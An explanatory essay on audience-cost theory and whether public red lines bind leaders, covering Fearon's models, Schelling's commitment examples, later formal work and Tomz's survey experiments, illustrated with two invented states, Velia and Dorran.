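# Audience costs and whether public red lines bind leaders

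## What a red line is and why threats are hard to believe

In international politics, a red line is a publicly stated limit on what a rival may do, with a stated or implied threat to act if the rival crosses it. Leaders draw red lines to deter rivals by making them expect to suffer if they act. Threats are easy to make, but carrying them out often hurts the side that made them, so the rival has good reason to doubt them. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, the political scientist James Fearon (1994) proposed an influential answer: a leader who backs down in a public confrontation is punished politically at home, and the prospect of that punishment helps the other side learn what the leader would really do. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) counted more than 400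 references to audience costs in scholarly journals prompted by Fearon's article, but they found hardly any sign of the mechanism in the crises since 1945 that they examined.

### The parts of a red line

*All Blushes of Autumn*, a PONARS Eurasia memo on Russian threats during the war in Ukraine, follows Bruno Tertrais in defining the drawing of a red line as an attempt to influence an adversary through "(mostly public) statements" that set a threshold and promise some counteraction if the adversary deliberately crosses it. A red line therefore has a forbidden act, a threatened response and an audience that hears the statement. The theory of audience costs depends on who is in that audience.

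President Kennedy drew an unusually explicit red line on October 22, 1962, in the address that opened the public phase of the Cuban missile crisis. He said the United States would treat a nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Americas as a Soviet attack on the United States, "requiring a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". The economist Thomas Schelling singled out this passage in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Kennedy clearly identified the act that would trigger retaliation and threatened a severe, though not fully specified, response. His audience included both Moscow and the American public.

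Many red lines are vaguer than this. According to the German broadcaster DW, President Biden warned Israel in 2024 against a ground offensive in Rafah, in southern Gaza, but left open what he would do beyond reducing military aid. The White House later said that Israel's actions did not amount to a "major ground operation" and so had not crossed a red line. Israel is an American ally rather than a rival, but the warning had the same two parts, an act and a response, and both were vague.

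A threat can be clear about what it forbids but vague about what the response will be. Schelling observed that in Cold War Berlin, the West had committed itself to a clearly bounded area and stationed its own troops there, so everyone knew what the Soviets must not do. The West's response was open-ended. It would be in proportion to the provocation, but no one could tell where it would stop. The Western commitment to the city as a whole, including the Soviet sector, was weaker. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, Western governments could read their obligation as not requiring force, and Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected them to prefer that reading. A rival who sees a loophole in a leader's commitment will expect the leader to use it.

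A leader can also give the same warning privately, through an ambassador or in a closed meeting. Only the rival's government then hears it, which changes what the leader has at stake. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) called pledging one's reputation a powerful means of commitment, and sometimes the only one. He pointed out that the pledge works only if the audience knows both the opening position and the outcome. A private warning still puts something at risk, because the rival will remember whether the leader meant it and the two governments will meet again over other business. But voters who never heard a threat cannot punish a leader for dropping it. Schelling added that a negotiator with no public of his own may try to shut out the other side's public for this reason.

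### Why words alone carry little information

Take two invented states, Velia and Dorran, on either side of a strait. Dorran's leaders are thinking of building a naval base on an island in the middle of it. Velia's president announces on television that Velia will bomb the base if Dorran builds it.

Whether she would do so depends on her resolve, meaning how willing she is to fight or accept losses over the issue. Dorran's leaders cannot observe this directly. Suppose Velia would lose 10 units from an unopposed base, and bombing would get rid of it. A resolute president would lose 6 from the bombing and the war that follows, so she would rather bomb, while an irresolute one would lose 15 and would rather live with the base. Dorran would gain 8 from an unopposed base and lose 20 in a war. Before anyone speaks, its leaders put the chance that they face a resolute president at one in five. Building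 the base would then gain Dorran 2.4 on average (four-fifths of 8, minus one-fifth of 20), and it remains worthwhile until the chance of being bombed passes two in seven, or about 29 percent.

Now the president makes her announcement. If only a resolute president would make it, Dorran's leaders would drop the plan at once. But an irresolute president has even more reason to make it, because a believed threat saves her 10, the full loss from the base, while it saves a resolute president only the 6 she would have lost by fighting. Since both would make the same announcement, Dorran still puts the chance that she is resolute at one in five, and it builds the base. Game theorists call this kind of message cheap talk because sending it carries no penalty. The listener learns very little from it when the sender gains from being believed whether or not it is true.

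This problem also hurts leaders who mean their threats. If Velia's president is resolute, she bombs the base, and Velia loses 6 and Dorran loses 20. Dorran would not have built the base had its leaders known she would bomb it. China may have been in a similar position in 1950, when United Nations forces under American command advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border. According to Schelling, the Chinese seriously tried to warn that they would fight, and the Americans either missed the message, misunderstood it or did not find it credible. China then entered the war.

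Cheap talk is a simplification, because real declarations usually have some consequences for the country that makes them. Schelling noted that Kennedy's threat of full retaliation was hard to reconcile with his own administration's doctrine of proportionate response. He still thought that affirming such a policy must have made all-out war somewhat more likely if a missile had been fired, since officials would have taken the statement as an instruction. Some threats are credible without any declaration. Schelling observed that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. Threats are harder to believe when they commit a country to something it might, on reflection, prefer not to do.

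### Making retreat costly

In those cases the problem becomes acute after deterrence has failed. The threat was meant to stop Dorran from building the base. Once the base stands, bombing it cannot undo Dorran's decision to build. It can only replace one loss with another, which an irresolute president would consider worse. Schelling distinguished two kinds of warning. Someone who says he will fight if attacked may simply be reporting what he would want to do anyway. Someone who threatens massive retaliation against a small encroachment is threatening an act that he would have no incentive to carry out, before or after the encroachment. He benefits from having made the threat, not from fulfilling it. But he does have an incentive to commit himself in advance to fulfilling it, because if the commitment is convincing he will probably never have to.

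Schelling illustrated such binding with the sale of a house. A buyer values the house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows this, so a flat refusal to go higher sounds like a bluff. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. He can show the seller the contract to prove that he has no reason to go higher. The seller could respond by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling remarked that bets with many people would be harder to cancel, since someone would have to bring all of them into the negotiation.

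That remark partly explains why the public looks like a useful holder of the bet, since Velia's president cannot easily buy off several million viewers. Schelling saw national representatives using the public in a similar way when they made statements before a negotiation to arouse an opinion "that permits no concessions to be made".

The best-known illustration of the tactic, which Snyder and Borghard trace to Schelling, comes from the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses face. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. One driver pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window where the other can see it. He gains the advantage by giving up his own ability to swerve, because the other driver now has to swerve to avoid a crash.

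Throwing out the steering wheel depends on the other driver seeing it happen, still having time to turn, and not having thrown out his own. Schelling acknowledged these limits. If each side commits itself before learning that the other has done so, both are stuck in incompatible positions. A commitment may also demand more than the other side can concede.

A public threat is a weaker device than a missing wheel, because the leader can still turn. Schelling allowed for both versions when he described a government that "just cannot help it", or one that "some overwhelming cost of not reacting" would oblige to act. Audience costs belong to the second version, and they need not be overwhelming if the choice was already close. Suppose Velian voters would impose an extra cost of 6 on an irresolute president for breaking a public promise. Doing nothing about the base now costs her 16 instead of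 10, and bombing still costs 15, so she would bomb. If Dorran's leaders can work this out, they will not build, and she bears no cost. If they cannot, or if they have staked their own careers on the base, the same penalty that could make her threat believable pushes her into a war that costs 15 over an island worth 10 to her.

In a later article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) called this tying hands. The leader creates a penalty that he suffers only if he fails to follow through. Fearon contrasted this with sinking costs, where a leader spends money in advance, for instance by mobilising troops, and cannot recover it whatever happens later.

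### The issue, the state's standing and the leader's standing

When a rival crosses a line, a leader may have several reasons to act, and an audience cost is only one of them. Another is the issue itself. A hostile base in the strait is just as bad for Velia whether or not the president ever mentioned it.

A state may also carry out a threat to protect its standing abroad. Schelling held that a country's threats are interdependent, so the United States had to react in one place because otherwise the Soviets would not believe that it would react in another. He thought Washington's reputation mattered most with the Soviet and Chinese leaders. Velia may likewise bomb the island to deter its other neighbours from building. A state's standing can be at risk even when nobody has made a threat. Schelling judged that the United States had "only the slightest commitment, if any" to help India against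 a Chinese attack. After the two countries fought in 1962, he suspected that if an attack threatened to take over India, Washington might be virtually as committed as if it had signed a treaty.

Finally, backing down can hurt a leader's standing at home, but only part of that damage counts as an audience cost. Snyder and Borghard define domestic audience costs as the political damage a leader suffers "simply for failing to carry out a public threat". They take this from Fearon, who distinguished the loss from conceding the issue, which is the same however late the leader concedes, from any losses added by the crisis itself. Fearon counted both international and domestic audience costs among the added losses, but the debate since has been mostly about the domestic ones. Suppose that 60 percent of Velians approve of their president. If she says nothing and Dorran builds the base, her approval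 falls to 50 percent. If she threatens to bomb it and then does nothing, her approval falls to 42 percent. The audience cost is 8 points, because she would have lost the other 10 even if she had made no threat.

Some scholars use the term more loosely, for any public anger at a leader who fails to protect the nation's honour. Snyder and Borghard object that a hawkish public will punish weakness whether or not the leader has made a threat, and that this has little to do with the theory. The distinction matters when judging whether red lines bind. A president who bombs the island after promising to do so may have acted because she thought the base intolerable or worried about the neighbours. Her promise bound her only if she would have let the base stand had there been no added penalty for breaking her word.

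Proposals to stop a rival's progress in artificial intelligence by force or sabotage would seem to call for a public limit on that progress. Unlike a naval base, which people can see and point to, such progress is gradual, and there may be no single day on which the rival plainly crosses the limit. Schelling thought that convincing commitments usually have to be qualitative, because a numerical scale is "too continuous to provide good resting places", except at round numbers or where some principle fixes the figure. It is disputed whether a public promise would hold a leader to a limit of this kind. Voters might remember the promise and insist on it, or the leader might be able to say at each new advance that the rival had not yet reached the forbidden level.

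## How Fearon's theory says public threats tie a leader's hands

In the example of the naval base, the Velian president faced a fixed penalty for breaking a single promise. In his 1994 article, Fearon studied a crisis in which the penalty for retreat keeps growing while two governments confront each other in public. He modelled the crisis as a political "war of attrition", a type of game that need not involve any fighting. Two players want the same prize, each can give up at any moment, and the one who holds out longer gets it.

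### How the game works

Two states dispute a prize, such as a piece of territory. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate, which here means only keeping the confrontation going. The crisis ends as soon as one of them attacks or backs down. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates the payoffs in a convenient form:

| How the crisis ends | What the leader gets |
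|---|---|
| The rival backs down first | v |
| The leader backs down at time t | −(c × t) |
| Either side attacks | −w |

The prize is worth v to the leader, and war costs w. This cost already accounts for the chance of winning and the gains from victory. Fearon assumes that war is still a loss overall, so both leaders would rather have stayed out of the dispute than fight over it. (He uses w for the war payoff itself, a negative number, so his sign is the reverse of Özyurt's.) Each leader knows his own cost of war, but only how likely each possible cost is for his rival. A leader with a low w is resolute, and the difficulty of the crisis is that nobody else can see his w.

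The audience cost is c × t, where t is the amount of escalation so far and c is the rate at which the cost grows. Only the leader who backs down incurs it. Fearon assumed for simplicity that the cost grows linearly, so a single number, c, represents how strongly a leader's domestic audience reacts.

Fearon's model assumes that the cost of backing down grows as a confrontation continues, and much of what follows depends on this assumption. Fearon appealed to domestic opponents who would deplore the "loss of credibility, face, or honor", and a longer confrontation presumably gives them more to deplore. Özyurt suggests another reason. A leader who has kept up a hard line for weeks has come closer to convincing people at home and abroad of his determination, which would help him in the next election and the next dispute. The later he retreats, the more of this benefit he loses. Neither argument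 shows that the cost must rise in every crisis.

### The point of lock-in

Suppose Velia and Dorran now dispute ownership of the island itself, and war would cost each leader 30. Velia's president faces a lively press and an opposition eager to embarrass her, so her audience cost rises by 5 a week. Dorran's premier controls most of his country's newspapers, so his rises by only 2 a week.

After three weeks, backing down would cost her 15 and him 6, so both would still rather retreat than fight. At six weeks, her cost of retreat reaches 30, the same as the cost of war. After that she would rather fight, so she is locked in. In general, a leader is locked in once the cost of retreat, c × t, exceeds the cost of war, w. Lock-in therefore begins at time w ÷ c, which is 30 ÷ 5, or six weeks, for her and 30 ÷ 2, or fifteen weeks, for him.

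If both leaders knew all these numbers, there would be no crisis. After week 6 the president would never retreat, so the premier would have to choose between backing down, which would lose him a little over 12, and going to war, which would lose him 30. He would back down. Because he can foresee this, and waiting would only increase his loss, he gives way on the first day and loses nothing to his audience. The president has no reason to give way before week 6, because she knows he will back down if she holds out until then. Özyurt shows that this is the only outcome consistent with both leaders reasoning correctly at every stage. The leader whose audience angers more quickly therefore wins the island without incurring any audience cost.

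War becomes possible because the leaders do not know each other's costs of war. Suppose the premier believes that war would probably cost the president 90, when the true figure is 30. At 90, she would not reach lock-in until week 18, three weeks after him, and she would be the one to back down. So he stays in. She actually reaches lock-in in week 6, but he sees no sign of it. She does not attack at once, because waiting does her no harm if she does not intend to retreat, and he might still give way. In week 15 his cost of retreat reaches 30. Both leaders now prefer war to backing down, and one of them attacks. Each loses 30, although either could have dropped the claim in the first few days with almost no loss.

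The example assumes that audience costs can exceed the cost of a war. Survey evidence supports this assumption. Trager (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, estimated that audience costs can become so large, relative to the approval lost by fighting, that in some circumstances a president would surely prefer a war he will not win. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, considers the assumption essential to Fearon's results but doubts that it holds in practice, where he thinks leaders "barely have access to" a lever of this strength. A penalty smaller than the cost of war might still make a leader hesitate before threatening, but it could not make him fight a war he wanted to avoid.

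### Why the leader with the angrier audience yields less

Fearon found that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. When both leaders know how willing the other is to fight, this is easy to see because the side with the weaker audience backs down at once. The result also holds when they have to guess, though it is less obvious why.

Özyurt's version of the game makes the reasoning easier to follow. He keeps Fearon's rules but replaces the range of possible war costs with two kinds of leader: a stubborn one who never backs down, and a flexible one who pretends to be stubborn as long as that seems worthwhile. Neither leader knows which kind he is facing.

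A flexible leader stays in the crisis for another week in the hope that his rival will give way, but he risks having to retreat later at a higher audience cost. The Dorran premier's audience cost rises by only 2 a week, so even a small chance that the president is about to yield will keep him in. The president's rises by 5 a week, so she stays only if he is considerably more likely to yield. In equilibrium, where neither leader could do better by changing plans alone, the expected gain from the rival's yielding must exactly balance the added audience cost of waiting. Each side's weekly rate of yielding therefore depends on its rival's audience cost. The rate equals c ÷ (v + c × t), where c is the weekly rise in the rival's audience cost, v is the value of the prize to the rival, and t is the number of weeks the crisis has lasted.

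If the island is worth 40 to each leader, the premier initially yields at a rate of 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5 percent a week, and the president at 2 ÷ 40, or 5 percent a week. Both rates fall as the crisis goes on because each leader's accumulated penalty grows. A leader escapes that penalty if the other yields, so as it grows, a smaller chance of the other yielding is enough to keep him waiting.

The advantage is larger still on the first day. Suppose each leader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is stubborn. Özyurt's formulas then imply that the premier has a 65 percent chance of giving up immediately, while the president never does. If the premier doesn't give up then, the crisis can last until week 6. By that point every flexible premier would have yielded, which is 80 percent of cases, and the president would have yielded in 23 percent. That leaves about a 15 percent chance that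 neither yields and the two states go to war.

Özyurt devised his version to show that this advantage is not guaranteed. A leader who yields readily when flexible quickly gains a reputation for stubbornness when he does not yield. If the premier is still holding out after a few weeks, the president has strong reason to think him stubborn, because a flexible premier would probably have yielded by then. He learns less from her persistence. This effect outweighs the advantage when the initial odds that a leader is stubborn exceed the value of the prize divided by the cost of war, which in this example is 40 ÷ 30, or 1.33. If the chance of stubbornness is 60 percent, the odds are 1.5. The president then has a 24 percent chance of giving up on the first day, while the premier never gives up that day.

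A strong domestic audience can be a handicap, especially when the disputed prize is worth little compared with the losses from a war over it. Özyurt points out that Fearon concluded the opposite, that both democratic and authoritarian leaders would want to be able to generate large audience costs. The two models differ only in how they represent uncertainty about the opponent, and the logic of audience costs doesn't establish which representation is more accurate.

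### Why military strength drops out

Fearon's other main result is that once a crisis has begun, publicly observable measures of the two sides' military capabilities and interests in the dispute have no direct effect on which side backs down. This is less intuitive, because one would expect the weaker state to back down.

The explanation is that visible weakness affects which governments enter a crisis in the first place. Suppose everyone knows that Dorran has the smaller navy. A Dorran government with an ordinary appetite for risk would concede the island quietly or never claim it. Governments that press the claim in public anyway have some hidden reason to persist, such as an unusual willingness to accept losses, and their rivals know this. Visible weakness has already kept out the governments it was likely to deter, so it no longer predicts which of the rest will yield.

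The same pattern appears in Özyurt's formulas. The cost of war, which is where military strength would enter, affects how likely the premier is to give up on the first day and how long the crisis can last. After that first day, the weekly rate at which either leader yields depends on the value of the prize and the audience costs, but not on the cost of war.

Strength may still decide most international disputes before they become crises. Someone who looked only at the crises that did occur could easily underestimate its influence, and could underestimate audience costs in a similar way if leaders also choose their public threats with care.

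Fearon suggested that democracies have stronger domestic audiences and should therefore signal their intentions more credibly. He called this link to democracy a "plausible working hypothesis", and Slantchev emphasises that the model contains nothing about political systems. Researchers have tested the hypothesis extensively on records of past disputes, but its failure would not by itself refute the model, since it might only mean that some autocrats also have demanding audiences.

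### Revealing resolve and creating it

In Fearon's model, audience costs reveal how resolute a leader already was, and they can also give an irresolute leader a new reason to fight.

A leader's resolve becomes clearer the longer a public confrontation lasts. A leader who dreads war has good reason to back down early, while retreat does little political damage, whereas one who would fight if necessary can stay. Each week that the Velian president remains in the crisis, the premier should raise his estimate of her resolve, because more of the presidents who dread war would have backed down by then. In Fearon's account, this is how leaders learn each other's real preferences between a settlement and a war. A threat made at the start of a crisis reveals little, but it can reveal a good deal once the leader has refused to back down even as the political damage from retreating grows.

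The penalty's other effect is to create resolve, as it did in the dispute over the naval base. A resolute president would have bombed the base anyway, but an irresolute one became willing to fight only because she had made a threat and would be penalized for backing down.

A public threat can succeed without binding the leader if it convinces the rival that the leader was already willing to fight. When a leader makes a threat and the rival holds back, an observer cannot tell from the outcome whether the threat bound the leader or only revealed that willingness.

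In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated audience costs country by country. They found that raising one country's costs encourages it to start disputes, because it can count on standing firm later and on its opponent giving way. But they also calculated that larger audience costs would make the world more peaceful.

### Tying hands compared with sinking costs

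In 1997, Fearon distinguished tying hands, where a leader suffers only if he backs down, from sinking costs, where he spends in advance. This distinction separated commitment from signalling. Martin (2010) writes in *International Institutions* that earlier work had often confused the two. A sunk cost does not commit the leader, because it leaves his choice between fighting and giving way unchanged. But it can persuade the rival that he cares about the issue, since he was willing to spend so much on it.

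Fearon compared the two methods in a pair of simple games and found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. A rough calculation for the naval base shows how both can be true. Suppose the irresolute Velian president can either spend 4 on a naval exercise or make a public pledge with an audience cost of 6, and that either would stop Dorran four times out of five. With the exercise, she loses 4 if it works and 14 if it fails, since she would still rather tolerate the base, at a loss of 10, than bomb it. Her average loss is 6. With the pledge, she loses nothing if it works, but if it fails she bombs the base and loses 15. Her average loss is 3. The pledge halves her average loss but raises the chance of war from zero to one in five.

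The comparison favors neither method, because it assumes that both succeed equally often. It also includes the case where the president pays for the exercise and then backs down, which never happens in the equilibria of Fearon's games. In those equilibria, leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal, so those who have paid for the signal or created a penalty for backing down respond when challenged.

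For public threats, this result follows from what the rival infers. Suppose the president can word her threat loosely, so that the penalty for dropping it would be only 2, or plainly, so that the penalty would be 6. A resolute president has no reason to prefer the loose wording, because she intends to bomb the base and does not expect to incur the penalty. Dorran's leaders know this, so if they hear a loose threat, they conclude that the president wanted a small penalty for backing down, and they build. An irresolute president knows that a loose threat will not help her, so she must either speak plainly, which will commit her to fight, or say nothing.

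In practice, however, leaders often word their threats ambiguously, as Biden did over Rafah, and some of them bluff. Fearon acknowledged that the inference that rules out bluffing in his model does not seem to operate in every real case, but he did not explain why. Part of the reason may be that resolute leaders also have grounds for being vague. According to Slantchev, a blunt threat may provoke the opponent into attacking, make conceding more politically damaging for the opponent, or draw other states into the dispute. If resolute leaders are sometimes vague too, a vague threat does not identify a bluffer, so the rival learns less from it. The vague wording also leaves the leader who made the threat a way out.

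### Signals that work in both ways

Few actions are purely one type of costly signal. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, notes that Fearon saw few pure examples of sinking costs, although scholars usually cite troop mobilisation as one. When President Clinton prepared to intervene in Haiti, he used what Fearon described as a massive mobilisation that "created very significant audience costs". The mobilisation cost money, but it also made calling off the operation more embarrassing.

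Mobilisation can tie a leader's hands even if no voter is watching. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, built a model around the fact that armies mobilise in order to win. If striking first brings no advantage and each side's chance of victory equals its share of the total forces, a state that doubles its forces against an equal opponent raises its chance from one-half to two-thirds. If the territory is worth 60, the expected gain from fighting rises by 10. The money spent on mobilising is gone whether or not the state fights, so war is now more attractive than it was before. In this setting, Slantchev finds that bluffing can occur in equilibrium, unlike in Fearon's games, and that both sides can arm themselves until each prefers war to giving in. This outcome is much like a double lock-in, but it doesn't require a public audience.

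Domestic opinion is only one possible source of commitment for a leader defending a red line. If a government declares a limit, moves ships towards the rival and then fights, moving the ships may have committed it to fighting more than the declaration did.

Quek extends Fearon's distinction in another direction. He observes that two separate questions lie behind it: whether the leader pays now or later, and whether he pays in any case or only if he fails to follow through. Crossing the two gives four kinds of signal:

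| | Paid in any case | Depends on whether the leader follows through |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Paid later | Instalment costs | Tied-hands costs |

Building a military base abroad is a sunk cost, while guarding and running it is an instalment cost, because it commits the government to further spending for years. A reducible cost is one the leader bears at the outset but can recover by carrying out the threat. In experiments, Quek found that sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs all improved credibility when they were high, but did no better than a costless signal when they were low. Only reducible costs helped even at a low level. If governments judge signals roughly as his participants did, a leader who would lose only a point or two of approval by backing down gains no credibility from that risk.

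### Four premises to test

Fearon's model shows what follows if backing down is costly and the cost keeps rising. It does not explain why an audience would impose the cost. For that reason Slantchev describes the core assumptions as lacking foundations in the behaviour of actual voters and politicians. To apply the model to a public threat by a real leader, one has to believe at least four things about the people involved:

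1. The threat is clear. Both the domestic audience and the rival can tell what conduct the leader has forbidden and what he has promised to do about it.
2. The audience notices default. People at home learn that the rival has crossed the line and that the leader has not acted.
3. The audience punishes default as such. It holds the broken word against the leader, over and above any anger about the lost issue.
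4. The opponent understands this. The rival's government knows that the leader will pay for backing down, and it takes the price into account before it acts.

The theory assumes that people notice when a leader fails to carry out a threat, and whether they do depends heavily on institutions. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that the theory implicitly requires a free press, because without one the public cannot reliably find out whether a leader's foreign policy has succeeded or failed. Even with a free press, a leader might hide his failure to enforce a red line if the crossing is technical or secret and only his own intelligence services can confirm it.

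The claim that people punish default as such is the most distinctive of the four and perhaps the hardest to justify. Chaudoin (2012) points out that it requires voters to value consistency, so that they object when a leader departs from an earlier promise, whether or not they like the new policy. Suppose most Velians think a war over the base would be a disaster. Their president threatens war, Dorran builds the base anyway, and she backs down. Voters who look only to the future should be relieved, and if they punish her, they are punishing her for doing what they wanted. Theorists have suggested that they might still do so because her retreat may imply that she is incompetent or may damage the credibility of whatever the country says next. Slantchev considers it quite difficult to construct a model in which voters, opposition politicians and leaders all pursue their own interests and voters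 still punish the leader. Surveys can at least establish whether people say they would punish a leader for backing down.

The threat must be clear and the opponent must understand it, but the leader has a motive to keep it vague and the opponent has a motive to look for vagueness. If the premier of Dorran thinks the president could present a retreat as something else, he will discount the audience cost before she tries to do so.

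Even if all four premises hold, a public threat binds the leader only if the penalty for backing down is worse than fighting. According to Slantchev, Fearon's original argument also requires that the leader has no other way to put pressure on the opponent, and that a public threat does not make conceding worse for the opponent. The second condition is doubtful. The opposing government has a public too, and conceding to a public ultimatum can look like surrender, so the threat may also bind the opposing leader.

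### Threats in a crisis and limits declared in advance

The literature that grew out of Fearon's 1994 article is mostly about threats that leaders make during a crisis, but a red line usually comes earlier. Months or years may pass between the declaration and the first act that might cross it, and the mechanisms in the 1994 model do not operate during that time. The two governments are not yet in a public contest, so the domestic penalty for backing down has no particular reason to grow. It may shrink as voters forget the statement or the leader who made it leaves office. The rival cannot learn anything from the leader's refusal to back down, because the contest has not begun. The rival also decides when and how to test the red line, and can choose an act that stops just short of crossing it.

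Fearon's 1997 account fits a red line better. Its definition of tying hands, as Quek quotes it, refers to a "would-be challenger" who has not yet moved, and Fearon meant the analysis to cover "the realm of grand strategy" as well as crisis diplomacy. A government that announces a limit in peacetime and suffers politically only if a rival later breaches it has tied its hands in this sense. But the 1997 games assume that the leader creates the penalty when sending the signal and has it from then on, and they don't address whether it would last until a later challenge.

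A public threat can bind a leader by only a narrow margin. The irresolute Velian president would bomb the base because the penalty of 6 increases her loss from 10 to 16 if she does nothing, and she would lose 15 by bombing. If half of that penalty has faded by the time Dorran starts to build, she would lose only 13 by doing nothing and would leave the base alone, so Dorran's leaders would do well to wait before building.

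She could repeat the threat when the first construction ships appear. That would open a public confrontation of the kind Fearon modelled in 1994, and her audience cost might start higher because of the old declaration. In the island dispute, her audience cost began at zero, rose by 5 a week and reached the cost of war in week 6. If voters remembered an earlier promise well enough that it began at 10, she would reach lock-in in week 4. Özyurt finds that a higher level of audience costs always helps a leader in the crisis, whereas a faster rate of increase sometimes hurts. On that reasoning, a remembered red line helps the leader who declared it, but only if people still agree, when the ships arrive, on what she said.

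## Do citizens punish a leader who backs down?

Theorists have suggested several reasons why citizens might hold a leader's broken word against her, in addition to any anger about losing the dispute itself. Since 2007, researchers have also asked survey respondents how they would react to a leader who backs down.

### Why voters might punish a retreat

Alastair Smith (1998) proposed that voters care about a retreat only as evidence of the leader's ability. They cannot see directly whether Velia's president is good at foreign policy, but they can see her threaten Dorran and then back down. If capable leaders seldom end up in that position, voters have reason to think she is less capable than her rivals, and they want a better leader in the next crisis.

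Alexandra Guisinger and Alastair Smith (2002) looked instead at the value of a reputation for honesty. A government with a record of honest threats can settle disputes easily because other governments believe it. If they catch a leader bluffing, they stop believing her. Her country loses that advantage while she is in office, so voters can regain it by replacing her.

Some voters may resent the humiliation of backing down without considering how it will affect them later. Fearon wrote of leaders who engage the national honour when they make a threat.

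In 1999, Kenneth Schultz raised a difficulty for the accounts in which voters do calculate. Good poker players bluff, so they sometimes get caught. A president whose bluffs work four times out of five may be serving her country well, and voters who remove her over the one that fails would be punishing a sensible policy.

Ashworth and Ramsay (2019), in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, answered Schultz by asking what rule voters would choose if they could commit to it in advance. In their model, two countries share a territory. The home leader can leave things as they are or demand more, and the foreign government responds to a demand with an offer or with war. Only the home leader knows how likely she is to win a war. The voters' rule sets her chance of staying in office after each outcome: no demand, a settlement or a war.

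Suppose Velia holds 40 percent of the territory and a war would do Dorran damage equivalent to 10 percent of it. In the model, Dorran's best offer equals the chance that the weakest leader who would make a demand would win a war, plus the damage Dorran would suffer. If only leaders with at least an even chance of winning make demands, Dorran offers Velia 60 percent. But a president who doesn't intend to fight could then also make a demand, accept the offer and gain 20 percent. If all such presidents did so, Dorran would learn nothing from a demand and would offer less. The citizens can prevent this by making a leader who settles less likely to stay in office. The model assumes that a leader values office as much as the whole territory, so lowering her chance of keeping it by 20 percentage points exactly cancels the gain from bluffing.

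Ashworth and Ramsay found that citizens should always punish a leader who starts a crisis and then settles, compared with one who never starts it, even though the settlement leaves the country better off. Whether they should also punish her for settling rather than fighting depends on how much the country already has and how damaging a war would be.

This gives voters a reason to want a reputation for punishing bluffs, but not a reason to punish any particular bluff. The citizens in the model follow a fixed rule and don't decide each time whether to apply it. Once Velia has the extra territory, its voters gain nothing by dismissing the president who won it, so their threat to punish her has the same weakness as her own threat to fight. If real voters punish retreats, they probably do so out of habit, anger or a judgement about the leader rather than because they have worked out the best rule.

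### Tomz's experiment

The historical record is poor evidence of how heavily voters punish empty threats, because leaders tend not to make threats that voters would punish them heavily for abandoning. A survey experiment avoids this selection effect because the researcher randomly chooses which respondents read about an empty threat.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) introduced the experiment that most later researchers have adapted. Michael Tomz surveyed a representative sample of 1,127 American adults, who all read about a crisis in which one country sent its army to take over a neighbour. He randomly varied the background, including whether the invader was a democracy or a dictatorship, how strong its army was, why it had attacked, and whether its victory would hurt the United States.

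In the "stay out" version, the president said that the United States would keep out of the conflict. In the "empty threat" version, the president said that American forces would push the invaders out if the attack continued, but sent no troops when it did. Respondents then said whether they approved of how the president had handled the situation. The invader took over its neighbour in both versions, and each respondent read one version, chosen at random, so any reliable difference in approval had to come from what the president said.

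Disapproval among respondents was 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. This corresponds to the 8-point gap between the two Velian presidents who let Dorran build its base, one after a threat and one in silence.

In other versions, the president went further before backing down, such as by sending troops to the region. The penalty grew with the level of escalation, as Fearon's model requires. In the model the penalty also rises with time, but the versions differed in how far the president had gone. The experiment therefore supports the idea that citizens punish a leader more for backing down after taking bigger steps towards war. It provides less evidence about a leader who has only repeated the same threat for months.

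Tomz found the penalty throughout the population, and it was especially large among politically active people, who have the most influence on governments. He also asked respondents to explain their disapproval. Many said they were concerned about the credibility of the country or the president abroad, which fits the account by Guisinger and Smith, although Tomz regarded this evidence as preliminary. Having already expressed disapproval, respondents may also have chosen a reason because it sounded respectable.

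### Disapproval of the threat and of the retreat

Only one of Tomz's two presidents broke his word, but he was also the only one who had threatened war. Some respondents may have disliked the threat itself, whether or not he carried it out.

Adding a third group of respondents lets researchers separate these reactions. Suppose three groups of Velians rate their president on a seven-point scale. Those who read that she stayed silent while Dorran built its base give her 4.5, those who read that she threatened to bomb it and did so give her 4.0, and those who read that she threatened to bomb it and then did nothing give her 3.2. Tomz compares the first and last scores, which differ by 1.3. But she would have lost 0.5 of that even if she had carried out her threat, so only the remaining 0.8 comes from breaking her word.

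Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, made this division with American respondents. They called the part from threatening force the belligerence cost and the part from failing to follow through the inconsistency cost. On a seven-point scale, the belligerence cost was 0.56 and the inconsistency cost 0.80, for a total of 1.36. About two-fifths of what Tomz's design would have counted as punishment for backing down was therefore a reaction to belligerence. The estimates are not precise enough to show which cost was larger. The belligerence figure also includes whatever respondents thought of the fighting itself, because the president who kept her word had gone to war.

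Separating the belligerence cost from the inconsistency cost matters for judging how far a threat binds a president. Once she has made a threat, she can no longer avoid the belligerence cost. She can then only fight or back down, and the inconsistency cost is the difference in approval between those two choices. Ashworth and Ramsay make the same distinction, noting that Tomz measured punishment for backing down relative to staying out, whereas Fearon's model concerns punishment relative to fighting. They add that scholars often treat the two as interchangeable.

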